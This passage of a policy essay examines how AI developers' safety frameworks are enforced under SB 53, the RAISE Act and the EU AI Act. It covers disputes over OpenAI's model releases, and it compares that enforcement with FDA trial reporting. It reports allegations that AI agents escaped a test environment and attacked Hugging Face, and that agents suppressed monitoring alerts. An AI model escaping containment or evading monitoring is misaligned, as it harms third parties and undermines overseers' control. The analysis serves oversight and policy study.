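Under the 2007 Act, which requires US trials to post their results, a sponsor that breaks the rules can be fined up to $10,000. If it has not fixed the problem within 30 days of being notified, it can be fined up to $10,000 more for each further day. The government has since raised these amounts for inflation. The FDA usually starts with a warning letter and publishes a notice of noncompliance only if the sponsor still does not act.

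The FDA published its first such notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. The notice went to Acceleron Pharma over a trial of a kidney cancer treatment. By the end of 2024, the agency had published a handful of notices and had not fined anyone. The estimate that about three-quarters of trials miss the twelve-month deadline is from January 2025.

Detecting this kind of breach takes almost no judgement. The registry records when each trial ended and when its results arrived, so a simple program could list most of the trials with late results. The difficulty of coding outcomes therefore can't explain the FDA's record. An AI law could fail in the same way, even if it defined every duty as precisely as a date.

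### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

System cards have no equivalent of a journal's letters page, so an outsider who finds a discrepancy in one has to persuade the developer, the press or a government to take an interest. The Midas Project tried this in February 2026, a few days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The case could have become the first test of California's SB 53.

OpenAI had classed the model as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model. Because SB 53 makes a developer's framework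 binding, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

In the system card, OpenAI had interpreted its rule more narrowly, as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", that the statement in the card was meant to clarify it, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

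Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

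The benchmark argument is weaker than it seems, because even the best model available may fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and on the judgement of its own experts, including an internal safety advisory group.

An outcome auditor would judge OpenAI fairly leniently here, because its model card told readers which rule was at issue and why OpenAI thought the rule did not apply. xAI, by contrast, released Grok Code Fast 1 without mentioning the honesty limit that the model had failed to meet. COMPare's coders would not have had to decide whether OpenAI's reading clarified the rule or changed it, because the card disclosed that reading either way.

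A court's decision could depend on whether OpenAI changed its rule or explained what the rule had always meant. If the rule had always meant what OpenAI said, OpenAI did not break it. If OpenAI changed the rule, it was arguably still bound by the old one when it released the model, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework by publishing a new version, and a sentence in a system card is not obviously that.

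The law also bans false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer makes them in good faith and they are reasonable in the circumstances. That exception might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but on its face it does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. The same principle would favour the Midas Project here, but a judge might not apply it because a safety framework is not a contract.

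The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has since sued OpenAI over other events.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, including with the release of GPT-6 Astra. This time the group based its main complaint on something missing from the system cards, which makes the complaint much closer to an outcome audit.

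OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company is supposed to assign the model one of three risk tiers for each danger. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra.

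OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, so readers were warned about that danger. An auditor could translate some of the older labels into the newer tiers. But the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, so there would be no label to translate for that danger.

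A promise to assign a tier doesn't quite commit OpenAI to publishing it, but SB 53 mostly closes this gap. The law required OpenAI to publish a summary if it assessed Astra for loss of control, and if it made no such assessment, it seems to have broken its framework. OpenAI could still show that it reported the substance under another heading, so a coder would have to search the whole card before ruling that out.

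OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance, and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. OpenAI was still reporting under one framework after publishing another for regulators, which may be how the gap arose, but its reply does not explain the missing tiers.

### Who can act

The Midas Project can publish an allegation but cannot fine anyone or demand documents. These officials can, or soon will be able to:

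| Who | Law | Conduct it covers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | SB 53 | Breaking the framework, failing to publish, misleading statements about compliance | $1 million per violation |
| California attorney general | Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| New York attorney general | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same duties as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
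| European Commission, through its AI Office | AI Act | Breaking the Act's duties or withholding information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at SB 53's $500 million cut-off. A European fine of 3% could be much larger. However, the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers that have not signed it can try to show compliance with the Act in other ways. A missing result would therefore not automatically lead to a fine.

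Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. These could help because, under the other laws, someone first has to notice the discrepancy. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue deceptive business practices nationwide, including misleading safety claims.

Officials need both the power to punish and staff who can understand a system card. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. The workload could be heavy, because a system card can be much longer than a trial report.

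### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

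The suit does not appear to rest on a breach of OpenAI's published framework. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights a community shares. It does not cite SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow "its own internal policies", but as part of a broader claim that the company misled people about how safely it tested its models. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, Vinyas (2026) sorts the unfair-competition claims into creating a nuisance, deceiving people and developing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

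Bonta is comparing OpenAI's public assurances with its conduct, whereas an outcome audit compares two documents. OpenAI had said it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Outsiders could not have discovered this by comparing a framework with a system card.

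The older laws also offer remedies that suit the case. Bonta wants a court to impose fines, order changes to OpenAI's practices, and take away any profits from the alleged violations. The fines come to $5,000 for each violation that both defendants committed, so 200 such violations would match a single maximum fine under SB 53. The total could still be large, depending on how the court counts violations.

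One allegation closely resembles selective reporting. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. By that count, at most a third of the incidents were public. Nobody outside the company had a list to check the disclosures against, so the larger number emerged only when officials asked. The count alone does not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were or whether OpenAI had a duty to publish each one.

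Even officials had trouble getting details. The California Attorney General's Office formally demanded information from OpenAI at the end of September, according to its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the complaint, Bonta says the company responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

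These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit, and OpenAI disputes the picture they give. Its spokesperson said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI developer had identified. The spokesperson also said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

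### The incentive to promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that SB 53 requires companies to follow their own rules, but "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Johnston meant that the law is easy to obey, but a developer's lawyers could also conclude that the company should choose rules it can hardly break.

Suppose a developer promises 20 specific tests for each model, and each test has an independent 3% chance of not being run as promised because a deadline slips or the test becomes useless. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46% per model. If the developer promises only to assess risks by appropriate methods, the chance is close to zero, even if it runs the same 20 tests. Specific promises give the public more information but expose the developer to much more legal risk.

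It is hard to tell how much legal penalties have led developers to weaken their frameworks. xAI has dropped its numerical honesty limit, and Anthropic's legal framework attaches fewer binding safeguards to its risk tiers than one might expect. But developers were loosening their commitments before SB 53 existed, as Anthropic did in October 2024, so penalties cannot be the only cause. A $1 million fine would also probably worry these companies less than a delayed launch or a lawsuit with damaging publicity.

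The same incentive applies to voluntary disclosure. Boone reports that Bonta's suit cites OpenAI's October announcement that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. An attorney general can hardly ignore such an admission, but other developers may conclude that it is safer not to disclose similar problems unless the law requires it.

The usual response is to set a minimum for what a framework must contain, so that developers cannot escape penalties by leaving things out. Medical editors set such a minimum for trial registries in 2005. SB 53's list of required subjects is much looser, and the EU Code's rule on measurable risk tiers is somewhat stricter than SB 53's list.

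OpenAI's commitment to give every model a tier in each of four categories was specific enough for an outsider to notice that tiers were missing. This suggests that a minimum rule could work without prescribing the best test for each danger. A law could require developers to name a test, publish the result and state a conclusion for each major danger. Developers might still choose easy tests, so a regulator would need the power to reject an inadequate plan, as the medical editors could.

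Governments could also make precise promises less risky by adopting COMPare's rule on declared changes. If a developer replaced an outdated test and disclosed the change and the reason for it in the system card, the promise would legally count as kept. Governments would penalize only undisclosed changes. A company would then have little to fear from naming 20 tests, because it could account for most mishaps with a sentence in the system card.

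This leniency would be dangerous for rules about releasing a model. A developer should not be able to promise strong safeguards at a certain level of risk, reach that level, and excuse itself by announcing on launch day that it has changed the rule. The law could require developers to publish amendments to these rules some weeks before release, so that outsiders can object before the decision is final. OpenAI would then have had to publish its narrower reading of the cyber safeguards weeks before it launched GPT-5.3-Codex.
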